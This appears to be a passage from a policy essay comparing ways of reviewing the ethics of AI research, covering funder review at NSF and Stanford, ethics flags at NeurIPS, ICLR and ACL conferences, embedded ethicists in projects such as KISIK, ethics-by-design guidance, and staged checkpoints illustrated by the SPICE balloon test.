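In June 2026, NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced a draft that would replace the whole guide. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, lists the main changes for FASEB's members, including new rules on research security and dangerous biological experiments, and wider powers for NSF to suspend or end a grant. The list includes no statement on risks to society, but it is only a selection, so the full draft may cover the subject. Comments closed on 24 August, and the guidance was still a draft in September, when Neely (2026) reported on FASEB's response in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*.

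If NSF does eventually act, academic freedom will be a harder question for it than it was for Stanford. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers it turns down can look for money elsewhere. That is a fair answer for one institute at one university, but a much weaker one for a federal agency that funds every field of science and engineering. The Oxford worry about over-strict review would also matter more at NSF, because an overcautious national panel could hold back a whole line of research. Bernstein and colleagues accept that the question would need rethinking if the practice spread, and propose publishing the principles that panels use.

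### When the plan changes

The main objection to up-front review is that an approval covers the project the researchers described, and they may end up doing a different one. AI makes this more likely because its methods change quickly. The Oxford participants pointed out that the best technique for a study might change between its approval and its first day. Knight and colleagues note that ethics committees judge a study at one point in time and then rely largely on researchers' periodic reports and participants' complaints. Complaints offer little protection in the hospital project, because its patients may never learn that anyone used their records.

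Sometimes researchers carry out part of the plan before the review begins. One Stanford researcher told interviewers that the panel's comments might have changed the project, but that they were about data collection, which the team had already finished.

Defenders of up-front review can reply that it was never meant to settle everything. The hospital group will make many choices after it receives its grant, but the prediction target will be harder to change at any later review. The objection is therefore a better reason to add later reviews than to drop the first one.

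Reviewers can also ask for promises that will still apply if the plan changes. The tutoring team's promise to test its system on different groups of students holds whichever type of model it uses, whereas a promise to balance one dataset would lapse if the team switched to another. Another Stanford team, which was developing a way to sense stress at work, promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy protections in its design and why they matter. That promise would also apply after most changes of method, though it does less to prevent an employer from misusing the technology.

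Even durable promises need someone to check that they are kept. An IRB's rule on amendments helps somewhat, but it depends on researchers recognising that they have made a relevant change. Someone who switches to a new accuracy score halfway through the experiments may not think of it as an amendment.

The ESR's founders meant to cover this with the yearly check. In 2021 they were arranging for HAI to ask each team for a brief update on its ESR statement, including whether the project had changed in ways that called for another conversation. There is no public sign that this became routine. The 2024 letter to NSF describes the process in some detail but doesn't mention any follow-up. In the 2026 call, HAI asks seed-grant holders for a single report thirty days after the project ends. The report covers findings, impact, future plans and publications, but not the commitments they made to the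 panel. HAI may follow up informally, or have different rules for its large grants.

A yearly check would do little for the seed grants, because they last only a year and the research would be over when the update arrived. HAI could still add a question to the final report about what became of each commitment. The answers would come too late to help that project, but the panel would learn which kinds of promises researchers keep and could use that when reading the next round of proposals.

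The law on NSF has a similar weakness. It requires the director to encourage grant holders to update their account of risks and benefits in the annual reports they already write, but grant holders don't have to do so.

Some researchers return to the ESR without being told to. One Stanford team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while writing its ESR statement that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel encouraged the team to strengthen its safeguards. After consulting federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the researchers decided that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the ESR for more help, which led it to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. But this team was already worried about its work. After funding is released, the ESR mostly hears from researchers who choose to get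 in touch, and it was set up to avoid that kind of self-selection.

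## The case for review when the work is finished

Authors have to send conference reviewers the finished paper, so review doesn't depend on researchers choosing to get in touch. By then the hospital group has chosen its data, trained its model and measured how well it works. An up-front panel can only accept a promise to check the model's accuracy for patients who need an interpreter, but a conference reviewer can look for the result and ask for it if it is missing. The paper should also describe any method the group adopted after it won its grant, so the reviewer judges the work the group did.

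A reviewer of finished work still sees only the authors' account of it. NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to submit their code but tells reviewers in its handbook that they needn't read supplementary material. A group that never checked its model on some patients will struggle to hide this, but one that checked and left out a bad result could probably do so without being caught.

Conference rules also apply to everyone who submits, wherever they work. NeurIPS (2023) counted 13,321 submissions that year, while Stanford's panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) explains that the conference didn't require ethics board approval because access to boards varies greatly between countries. Where a university has no board, a conference reviewer may be the first person outside the team to ask about harm.

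Researchers also want to publish, which gives conferences influence over them. According to Partnership on AI's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), a report on a workshop for conference organisers and ethics experts, AI conferences do the job that journals do in other fields, so they help determine which work the field recognises. Conferences can also influence companies that never apply for a grant but like their staff to publish, though not the work those companies keep secret.

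### The 2018 proposal to change peer review

In *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), first posted in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative. They were members of the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Authors already advertised the benefits of their work, so in practice reviewers would ask them to add the harms and support what they wrote with references. Any reviewer could start with the next paper they received, without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

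One of their examples, similar to the hospital project, is a paper that uses data on people's behaviour or social media posts to predict illness, and whose authors describe the benefits of early diagnosis. Under the proposal, reviewers would reject the paper if it ignored privacy, security and discrimination. If the authors discussed these problems rigorously, the paper could be published even though it was likely to do more harm than good. The authors should then say which policies or further research might reduce the harm.

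The proposal is milder than it sounds, because a reviewer judges whether the account of the harms is adequate, not whether the world would be better off without the research. Hecht and colleagues were stricter about grants, because they doubted that taxpayers should fund work that would hurt them. They also thought that universities should count repeatedly choosing harmful projects against researchers in hiring and promotion. That could damage a career more than a rejected paper would, and universities would need a fair way to decide which projects were harmful.

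They expected authors to object that nobody can predict every use of a technology. They answered that authors already make predictions when they promise benefits, which is hard to dispute. They also expected some authors to paste in standard paragraphs, but thought even those would be better than no discussion of harms. To decide which harms were reasonable to expect, they suggested starting with any that had received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, but it would miss harms that journalists had not yet noticed.

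### From impact statements to ethics reviewers

In 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to state the possible good and bad consequences of their work, although those with very theoretical papers could say that this didn't apply. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares this requirement with other kinds of review, classing it as late and review by ethics committees and funders as early. But the requirement was broader than either, covering almost all research, immediate and distant effects, and both benefits and harms.

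Prunkl and colleagues hoped that researchers, who know the technical limits of their own methods, would spot some risks early, giving policymakers more time to respond. Impact statements might also show where the field agreed or disagreed about a risk. But they could be vague or biased, give readers false reassurance, or teach researchers to treat ethics as an afterthought. Asking computer scientists to assess social consequences could also trivialise the task, since few people would ask an ethicist to assess whether a fairness method is computationally feasible.

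Some researchers reacted with confusion or hostility. At the workshop Partnership on AI reported on, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-chaired the NeurIPS ethics review in 2021, said that many researchers still imagined throwing their results "over the wall" to engineers, who would be responsible for what happened next. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which authors still complete. Workshop participants thought checklists were good for starting reflection but could limit it to the items listed, and recommended combining them with open-ended statements.

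Ethics review of individual papers also began in 2020. The program chairs, who run the conference, sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, choosing only those that reviewers had flagged and that had strong technical reviews. They rejected four and accepted seven on conditions. According to the chairs, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), some authors had to rewrite their impact statement and others to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset.

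In 2021, NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them to all flagged papers, including technically weak ones. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) say in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the aim was to educate authors, who could use the comments in later work even if the conference rejected their paper.

Conferences on language technology were making similar changes. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted the ACM's code of ethics in March 2020, according to the ethics chairs of NAACL, its North American conference. In 2021 NAACL conditionally accepted seven papers. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* lists what most of their authors had to clarify, including how they handled research on people and what their ethics boards required.

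### What happens to a flagged paper

Suppose the hospital group submits its paper to NeurIPS in 2026, and a technical reviewer can't tell how the group protected the patients' privacy. The review form lists eight kinds of major concern, including data privacy, discrimination and environmental impact. She should raise an ethics flag only if the problem would justify rejection if confirmed, and she shouldn't also lower her score. If she is already sure there is a serious problem, she tells the area chair, who manages the paper's reviews, and doesn't need an ethics review.

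The flagged paper goes to ethics reviewers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked them to take up to five papers each, mostly during two weeks in July. The ethics reviewers comment on the risks and suggest changes, but they can't reject the paper. The authors can reply. The technical reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account, and in extreme cases the program chairs can reject the paper on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS says that when it has done this, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

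Other conferences differ mainly in who sorts the flags. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the program chairs check each concern and may then bring in expert reviewers. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, whoever raises a flag must justify it in writing, and the ethics chairs decide which papers need a full review. At ICML, another large AI conference, the explanation was optional in 2026, according to the review form in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). ACL's rule seems better, because NeurIPS reviewers flagged more than 112 papers in 2022 without giving any reason, and ethics reviewers sometimes struggled to find the problem.

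In 2021, ethics reviewers mostly asked authors to discuss an issue more fully. In other cases they recommended new experiments, a different dataset, better documentation or limits on access to the data or code. Conditional acceptance makes such recommendations binding, because the paper doesn't appear until the authors comply. The hospital group might have to report its model's accuracy for patients who need an interpreter, or release the weights only to people who sign an agreement.

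Replacing the prediction target would take far longer than the few weeks before the final version is due. NeurIPS rejected a single main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021, and it did so because the necessary changes weren't realistic in the time available.

The NeurIPS handbook also allows the conference to investigate a paper at any time, revoke its publication and inform the authors' institutions. The conference's code of ethics covers some research that ethics committees have let through. For example, it says that surveillance should not be used to predict sexuality, which could rule out systems like those that supposedly detect homosexuality from photographs.

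### How many papers it affects

The organisers' figures, with a newer count for ICLR, another of the main AI conferences, show how seldom a flag leads to a penalty:

| Conference | Papers flagged | Ethics outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected |
| NeurIPS 2022, main track | 419 | Not reported |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 | 4 recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
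| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 accepted on conditions |
| NeurIPS 2023, both tracks | 502 of 13,321 | Not reported |
| ICLR 2026 | 1,100 | Not reported |

All eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS 2021 became full acceptances. Together with the one rejection, they made up about one in a thousand submissions. NeurIPS also rejected a paper from its datasets track that year, partly for ethical reasons.

Five ICLR chairs screened the 190 flagged papers from 2023 and handled the simpler cases themselves. They sent the ethics committee papers that involved, for example, obvious risks to human subjects or a model already in use. At least 20 papers received a detailed review. The chairs gave priority to papers scoring above 4.5 out of 10, which saved effort but meant that many researchers with lower-scoring papers probably got no ethical advice.

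The 2026 figure comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), who counted the flags in ICLR's public reviews for *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They found 107 in 2022 and more than ten times as many in 2026. The conference grew a great deal over that period, so reviewers haven't necessarily become that much more vigilant. A flag also doesn't guarantee a change. Authors left the research itself unchanged in 83% of the 446 rejected or withdrawn papers that Nishi and colleagues traced to a later version.

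The NeurIPS organisers saw the fall in their flag rate, from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, as an encouraging sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Most of the fall came from the datasets track, where the rate dropped from about 25% to 11%. The rate barely moved in the main track, where reviewers had to name a specific concern for the first time, which may have deterred a few careless reviewers from flagging papers. The 2022 figures are also uncertain, because the 2023 organisers counted 474 flagged papers for that year, while Luccioni and colleagues had counted 500.

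Whether a paper gets flagged for ethics review depends partly on luck. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave the same 882 papers to two separate sets of committees. One set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three papers in common. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed roughly a quarter of the time about whether it had an ethical issue. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others had missed papers on generating faces or voices, which the chairs found late by searching for keywords.

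This weakens the claim that conference review reaches everyone, since authors who face the same rules do not all get the same scrutiny. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Dralle and colleagues, 2026) reports a security researcher's suggestion that ethics committees examine a random sample of papers as well as the flagged ones. This would be a partial remedy, and it would also give organisers some idea of how many problems reviewers miss.

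### Harm that has already happened

Bernstein and colleagues consider conference requirements worthwhile but object that they are "only enforced at the end of the research process", when some of the harm may already be done. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 senior and junior researchers about ethics at the four leading computer security conferences. The interviewees distinguished harm that comes from doing the research from harm that comes from publishing it. Researchers who find a flaw in a product and forget to warn its maker can often still do so while the paper is under review, but by then it is too late to prevent harm to participants they treated badly.

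In a study known as "Hypocrite Commits", researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux operating system without asking its developers. A leading security conference accepted the paper in 2021, and the developers objected. Rejecting the paper could not have given the developers a choice about taking part, because the experiment had already been done.

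In an earlier case, researchers studied internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. A networking conference published the paper in 2015 with a statement on the front describing the ethical controversy. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees approved of such statements as a warning to others. Other interviewees thought the statements set a bad precedent, partly because copies circulating online often leave them out.

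Defenders of late review answer that rejecting an unethical paper discourages later harmful projects. A former program chair told Hantke and colleagues that without any rejections, people willing to act unethically would have no reason to stop. Most of their interviewees would reject even important results obtained unethically. One junior researcher disagreed, because publishing a problem lets many people work on a solution. Rejection does not help the people already harmed, so the case for it depends on whether it deters others.

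The AI conferences' figures suggest that deterrence is weak, because an author who expects a one-in-a-thousand chance of a penalty has little to fear. The rules may still lead some authors to behave better before they submit, which wouldn't show up in the counts. USENIX Security was much tougher in 2025. It required an ethics section in every paper and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Authors will have noticed, but the penalty was for leaving out a section, not for harming anyone. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or using a language model to write theirs.

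Authors can also submit a paper elsewhere after it is rejected on ethical grounds. Two interviewees weren't worried about this, because a paper in a minor venue does little for a career. But another interviewee had seen one of the four leading conferences accept a paper that a different one had rejected on ethical grounds. Most interviewees liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four, though they doubted that separately run conferences could manage it.

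Late review is more useful against harms that publication or release would cause. When the hospital group submits its paper, no hospital has yet relied on the model to decide whom to call, so a reviewer can still ask for a warning about the patients for whom it works poorly. Limits on release may come too late, because NeurIPS allows authors to post papers before review and the group may also have put the model online.

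Three of the junior researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted to consult an ethics committee while still developing an idea, but at least four senior ones thought the committees were too busy. Two of the senior interviewees said that a service for authors with ethical questions about their papers had closed because few people used it and because the authors who most needed advice might not realise it.

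## The case for assessment throughout the project

Researchers can't ask for advice about a problem they haven't noticed. Supporters of continuous assessment therefore want someone to look for problems throughout a project. Their argument rests on an idea about technology policy that is more than forty years old.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have invested in it, their habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, apply this to AI in health care. A team can only deal with an issue that someone has identified, but an analysis made afterwards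 often comes too late, because people are already using the technology and it may have harmed some of them.

A single review happens either early, when the project is easy to change but information is poor, or late, when information is better but changes are difficult. Repeated assessment can do better if information improves before changes become too difficult. Suppose the hospital group's model does badly for patients with sparse records, and this first shows in month seven of a three-year project, when the early experiments are finished. Getting better data takes two weeks' work in the first six months, two months' work in the next six, and most of a year after that. A review in month one would miss the flaw, and by month 30 hardly anyone would agree to fix it. A team that reviews the project every three months would find the flaw in month nine and could fix it with two months' work.

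These figures are invented, and the argument depends less on them than on three assumptions.

The case for continuous assessment assumes that harm becomes visible while the project is running. Collingridge was writing about whole technologies, which can take decades to spread, whereas a research grant may last three years. A team can discover in an experiment that its model predicts poorly for some patients, but it can't observe hospitals using the predictions to turn away expensive patients, because no hospital has the model yet. Even weekly assessments could leave the team guessing about that harm when the project ends.

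The case for continuous assessment also assumes that projects gradually become harder to change. But the grant fixes the hospital group's prediction target almost overnight, and releasing the weights is just as abrupt. An ethicist who joins after the grant is awarded is too late to influence the target, even if she assesses the project regularly from then on.

Finally, someone has to be willing to act on the assessment's findings, even if that means losing two months when a rival group is about to publish.

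Collingridge had little faith in forecasting, so he advised keeping decisions easy to reverse. The hospital group could do this by requesting data on deaths and emergency visits as well as readmissions, in case it later needs a different target. That would conflict with data minimisation, the principle in EU data protection law that a project should use only the personal data it needs, so a European group would have to justify the extra fields.

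### Responsible innovation

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten turned this way of thinking into a framework in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013) and tried it out on SPICE, a British climate-engineering project. They treat responsibility as care for the future more than as blame for past failures. The framework has four dimensions, and a team has to keep returning to all of them.

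Anticipation means asking "what if" questions about plausible futures without trying to predict which one will happen. The hospital group might ask how a hospital would use the model if the hospital lost money on every readmission, as American hospitals can under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

Reflexivity means that a team examines its own assumptions and the limits of its knowledge. The team might realise that it chose readmission mainly because hospitals already record it, and that a patient might describe a bad recovery differently.

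Inclusion means bringing in people from outside the team, such as members of the public, early enough for them to question the purpose of the work. For the hospital group, these people would include patients and the nurses who will have to phone them.

Responsiveness is the ability to change direction based on what the team has learned. It is the most demanding dimension because it needs spare time and money as well as good intentions. A group that interviews thirty patients but has promised its funder a readmission model by March has little room to act on what the patients say.

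McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, share the broad aims of responsible innovation but have two reservations. First, Stilgoe and his co-authors wrote about all four dimensions largely as ways to improve governance, whereas McLennan and colleagues want to work beside developers and leave governance to others. Second, they object to a popular definition that ties responsible innovation to the acceptability of marketable products, because an ethicist shouldn't assume that technology is the best answer to a social need. In practice, a small laboratory could also agree with all four dimensions and still not know who was responsible for them.

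### Why audits come late

An audit checks a system against a standard, so it usually cannot begin until the system exists. McLennan and colleagues argue that guidelines for medical AI often focus on how a technology operates, by which point it is too late to influence its development much. Ethics committees often first assess an application when researchers want to test it in a clinical trial, after much of the development is over.

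One serious failure was an algorithm with a significant racial bias that affected millions of patients. It used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Outside researchers discovered the bias, so audits are clearly worth having. But the people who chose to predict cost could have checked whether it was a fair measure of illness before any hospital used the algorithm.

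The criticism applies mainly to audits of finished systems. CEN's approach, in which outside assessors follow a project from the start, is much closer to continuous assessment.

### Embedded ethics

Embedded ethics puts an ethicist or social scientist on the research team. McLennan and colleagues propose that ethicists and developers work through ethical issues together, from planning and ethics approval to testing and use in clinics. They count any uncertainty or disagreement about what the team should do as an ethical issue, including who will benefit from a device and whether it might replace human workers.

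They prefer to have one or more ethicists as dedicated members of the team. They cite Jeantine Lunshof, who worked for years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a centre for biologically inspired engineering, where she joined laboratory meetings, co-authored papers and helped draft research protocols. If a project can't afford this, an ethicist based elsewhere can attend its meetings regularly, in person or online. Calling in an ethicist only when the developers see a problem isn't enough, because they may overlook problems.

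The team should agree at the start how often these exchanges will happen and who will take part, and should review the arrangement from time to time. The ethicist doesn't have to follow a particular moral theory, but she should say which one she is using and why it suits the project. She also needs a basic understanding of machine learning and of the clinical field so that she can ask the hospital group useful questions about its data.

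The Technical University of Munich began piloting the approach in 2019, and Willem and colleagues report on seven health projects since then. They divide a project into three stages: design and proposal, research and development, and evaluation and publication. They also describe nine methods, which a team can combine as needed.

Two of the methods suit the beginning of a project. A literature review collects what others have written about the ethics of similar technology. A stakeholder analysis identifies who is involved, who is affected and where their interests might conflict. The ethicist may have to repeat both once the funder has approved the project.

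During the research, the ethicist can use ethnography, which means sitting in on everyday work, taking notes and asking why the team does things the way it does. In a Munich network developing brain technology for mental illness, embedded researchers studied how neuroscientists dealt with their patients. They found gaps in the plans for ending brain implant trials, such as the question of who would maintain a device afterwards, and concluded that the trials needed exit plans. A form might miss this kind of problem, which the embedded researchers found by watching the neuroscientists with their patients.

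Another method is the peer-to-peer interview, a conversation with a colleague about how she came to her subject, what shapes her working day and what she thinks the work is for. In a project on robots for older people, ethicists learned from these interviews how engineers imagined health care, then arranged workshops where the engineers met people who provide it. Willem and colleagues acknowledge that although a colleague may speak more freely, she may also leave out anything that would be awkward at work the next day.

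Focus groups and interviews bring in people from outside the team. Nursing students with no experience of robotics discussed scenarios from the robot project and suggested uses that the researchers hadn't thought of. In a project on skin disease, the ethicists interviewed patient representatives, scientists and people from the drug industry, and used the results to prepare policy recommendations.

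A bias analysis checks whether the data represent the people the system is for and whether the developers left out anything important. In METHAD, a project that built an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in medicine, the team looked for missing variables and added the relevant ones to the dataset and the user interface. Judging a treatment only by the years of life it might add would lead to bad advice, so the algorithm also needed estimates of the patient's quality of life afterwards. This is the clearest case in the paper of an ethical question changing a system's design. But METHAD was unusual because its subject was ethics and one of its four developers was an ethicist.

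In one project, researchers tested models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays and found that the performance gap between men and women was wider among older patients, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. A team that checked sex and age separately could have missed this.

Workshops give the team the findings while it can still use them. One workshop, on AI for diagnosing skin disease, covered a model's intended uses and weaknesses, and the discussion shaped the limitations section of a published paper. The paper also included a model card, a short standard summary for later users of where a model works and where it doesn't. In the robot project, engineers and nurses built a care robot out of LEGO bricks and then agreed on a framework for responsible research, which guided the rest of the work.

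The ninth method is publishing jointly, so that the ethical findings reach engineers and doctors as well as other ethicists.

The people who developed the method selected and reported these examples. The examples show that embedded researchers find things the rest of the team had missed, but they include less detail about what happened next. For instance, one finding was the need for exit plans, but a patient with an implant would also want to know whether anyone wrote the plan.

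### The KISIK project

KISIK, a German project on managing intensive care beds, ran from August 2022 to August 2025 and did work similar to the hospital group's. According to *KISIK*, a project page from BayFOR, the Bavarian agency that helped with the grant application, an intensive care bed costs around €1,500 a day and doctors plan capacity mainly from experience. The researchers set out to build software that would predict how long each patient would stay and make a recommendation to the doctor. They hoped that fewer operations would be postponed at short notice and fewer patients moved out too early.

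Three main partners shared the work, according to the University of Siegen's *KISIK*. A university group that specialises in health care operations worked on the forecasting, Augsburg University Hospital tested whether the methods were usable and acceptable in practice, and XITASO, a software company, developed a demonstrator.

A predicted number of days could affect who gets a bed, even though it looks neutral. BayFOR notes that, economically, the unit should ideally always be full, and that aim can conflict with letting a patient stay an extra night. The prediction could also be less accurate for some patients than for others, as happened with the hospital group's readmission scores.

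*From Embedded Ethics to Explainable AI* presents KISIK as the first in-depth case study of embedded ethics in a real medical AI project. The ethics work accompanied the system's development, and the team came to use explainable AI as common ground between the disciplines. Explainable AI techniques show what led a model to a particular prediction. For example, an ethicist who wonders whether a patient's age is driving a prediction can ask the engineers to check, and they can all discuss the same result.

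*From Embedded Ethics to Explainable AI* reports greater awareness of ethical issues throughout development, models that were easier to interpret, and better communication across disciplines. Interpretability is the most tangible of these results because it is a property of the system that a doctor might notice. Awareness is harder to value, since a team can become more aware of a problem without changing the design. A single case also can't show whether the engineers would have added explanations anyway, which is possible because explainable AI was already popular in medicine.

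*Beyond the algorithm*, an interview study in radiology and oncology that also recommends embedded ethics, found that what counts as explainable depends on a person's role and workflow. An explanation that helps an engineer find a mistake may be useless to a doctor who has a few minutes to find a patient a bed.

The collaboration seems to have continued after the grant ended. KISIK's lead researchers co-wrote *From code to critical care time* (Althammer, Hummel and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on introducing a length-of-stay system in intensive care under European rules. The University of Augsburg's catalogue lists the university's chair of moral theology among the institutes involved.

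KISIK also gives an idea of the cost. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time position throughout a project, depending on its scope. If a researcher costs about €80,000 a year, three years would cost €240,000. BayFOR lists KISIK's Bavarian funding as roughly €1 million, so the position would take nearly a quarter of it, which is above CEN's 20% ceiling. Willem and colleagues admit that many projects can't afford full embedding, particularly in poorer countries, and advise them to focus on certain phases and topics. That is sensible, but a project that embeds an ethicist only for the experiments still reviews some choices after making them.

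### Ethics by design

A team without an ethicist can still build ethical questions into its working procedure. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), written as guidance for the European Commission, explains how. It starts from six principles: respect for human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, the well-being of individuals, society and the environment, transparency, and accountability and oversight.

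They then turn each principle into requirements for the system. Respect for human agency, for example, means that a system must not make important decisions about people's lives without human oversight and a way to challenge the result. Fairness means that a proposal must specify how the team will ensure that data about people represent the population the system is for. Developers should treat these requirements like any other technical requirement, such as speed or accuracy.

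The requirements apply at six stages of development. A team doesn't have to go through the stages in a fixed order, and it can return to any of them.

| Stage | What the team should do | What this could mean for the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Check the aim against the principles and consult people the system will affect | Ask patients and nurses whether predicting readmission would help them |
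| Requirements | Check the planned tools, assess the risks and say who is responsible for what | Avoid a type of model whose predictions nobody can explain to a doctor |
| High-level design | Plan for explanations, records of decisions and human control | Let a nurse see why the model ranked a patient low, and overrule it |
| Data collection and preparation | Assume the data are biased until tests show otherwise | Check whether patients who need an interpreter are missing |
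| Detailed design and development | Test the algorithm for bias and protect any new personal data it creates | Guard each patient's risk score as carefully as the original record |
| Testing and evaluation | Test the system against the ethical requirements and fix failures as if they were bugs | Keep working if the model is accurate overall but fails some patients |

Dainow and Brey recommend a form of continuous assessment in which teams update the risk assessment at regular points as they learn more. They also want teams to record how they met each requirement. Such records would let a later reviewer of the hospital group's project see whether anyone had considered a different target and, if so, why the group rejected it.

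The approach is voluntary for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, although the programme has its own ethics checks and data protection law still applies. The document includes a disclaimer that it isn't official EU guidance, yet it repeatedly lists things that proposals and systems "MUST" do. It also seems to have been published in a hurry, because the text still contains what look like a reviewer's comments, including one suggesting separate advice for different types of data.

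Its greatest strength is that it sets out what a developer should do at each stage. The checklist at the end is weaker. The team must tick yes or no beside claims, for example that the system has no negative social impact on relevant groups. Few teams could know that, and the people filling in the form have an obvious reason to tick yes.

### Does anyone have to say yes or no?

An ethics committee has to approve or refuse a study, but an embedded ethicist may never face such a decision. Critics can fairly say that a team could listen to her for three years, change nothing, and never have to openly decide to ignore her advice.

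McLennan and colleagues deliberately give up any attempt to govern the technology because they think open discussion requires it. An engineer who knows that the ethicist could stop his project has a reason to hide parts of it from her, including the early doubts she most needs to hear.

They do propose some safeguards. The team should settle at the start who makes decisions, perhaps following the model of clinical ethics in hospitals, where ethicists advise and someone else remains responsible. It should also have a process for handling disagreements between ethicists and developers, and ideally publish its reasoning, including disagreements and unresolved issues. Publication would at least let outsiders see if the team had overruled its ethicist, although confidentiality rules may limit how much it can reveal.

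McLennan and colleagues concede that this won't always be enough. They note that ethicists may have far less power than the people they work with, and mention the prominent AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Without some enforcement, through regulation or certification, embedded ethics could become "ethics washing", in which a company uses its ethicists mainly to improve its image.

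Researchers can also mistake the ethicist's presence for approval. Willem et al. found that technical colleagues often wished embedded researchers would judge whether the research was ethical, in place of an outside ethics board. Willem et al. recommend defining the role at the start, partly so that the ethicist has time for her own analysis.

Ethics by design comes closer to having a decision point. Dainow and Brey say that a project should not proceed if its aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles, and that a system which works but fails its ethical requirements isn't finished. They also want named people to have the authority to enforce ethical decisions. In a small organisation, though, this could be a part-time role for a senior developer, who in the hospital group might well be the person who chose the prediction target.

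The objection is therefore strong against relying on continuous assessment alone. It is much weaker if the ethicist can take an unresolved disagreement to someone who controls something the team needs. If she warned the hospital group in month nine that its model was failing patients with sparse records, and the group decided to carry on, the funder could ask for an explanation before making the next payment.

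## The case for staged checkpoints

A funder that pays in instalments can ask for that explanation because the team needs the next payment. Supporters of staged checkpoints want to build this kind of leverage into a project from the start. A checkpoint is a fixed point or trigger at which somebody must assess the project before it can continue. Until the assessor is satisfied, the team does not get something it needs, such as money, data or permission to start an experiment.

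Companies that develop products have used staged checkpoints for decades. At each "stage gate", managers review what the team has learned and decide whether to keep funding the project. A research funder can make the same decision based on what the team has learned about possible harms.

Some checkpoints are set by date. The hospital group might face one at the end of month twelve, which is easy to enforce because the date is fixed in advance. But by then the team may have nothing to show, or may already have taken the step that most needed review. Other checkpoints are triggered by events, such as the first time a nurse sees a prediction or the day the weights go online. These suit steps that are hard to undo. However, the team usually knows about the event before anyone else does, and if it adds a second hospital's records without reporting it, outsiders may never find out.

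Neither kind of checkpoint helps with choices the team made before the first checkpoint, such as a prediction target fixed in the grant agreement.

### The SPICE balloon test

The clearest example of a checkpoint that held research back is from outside AI: SPICE, the British climate-engineering project on which Stilgoe and his co-authors tried out their framework for responsible innovation. Its researchers were studying whether particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as particles from a large volcanic eruption do. Cressey reports in *Canceled*, a *Nature* news article, that the project came out of a 2010 workshop and received £1.6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder.

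Most of the work took place at desks and in laboratories. The exception was a plan to float a balloon one kilometre above a field in Norfolk and pump 150 litres of water, about two baths' worth, up a hose to it. The team wanted to use this one-twentieth scale model to learn how the balloon and its tether would move in the wind.

EPSRC made the outdoor test conditional on passing a stage gate. The review panel included atmospheric scientists, engineers, social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group. It used five criteria:

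- The test was safe, and the team had identified the main risks and reduced them to an acceptable level.
- The test complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team would explain clearly what SPICE was for, so that people could have a balanced discussion about it.
- The team had described future uses and their effects, and had a way of revisiting them as new information came in.
- The team had ways of finding out what the public and other interested parties thought of those uses.

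An ordinary safety review would have ended after the first two, and a test releasing a small amount of clean water over an empty field would surely have passed. The other three concern what the test might lead to. In this respect the panel was more like Stanford's ESR than an institutional review board.

The panel met in mid-June 2011. It let the team go on preparing the balloon but wanted more work with a wider range of interested parties, according to Matt Watson, the University of Bristol scientist who led the project (Watson, 2011, *DECC response to HOME as reported by geoengineeringpolitics blog*). In September the team announced the test date, and more than fifty organisations signed a petition against the test. The government postponed it for at least six months. Watson insisted that the decision came before the campaigners' letter arrived and was meant to give the researchers time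 to finish consulting.

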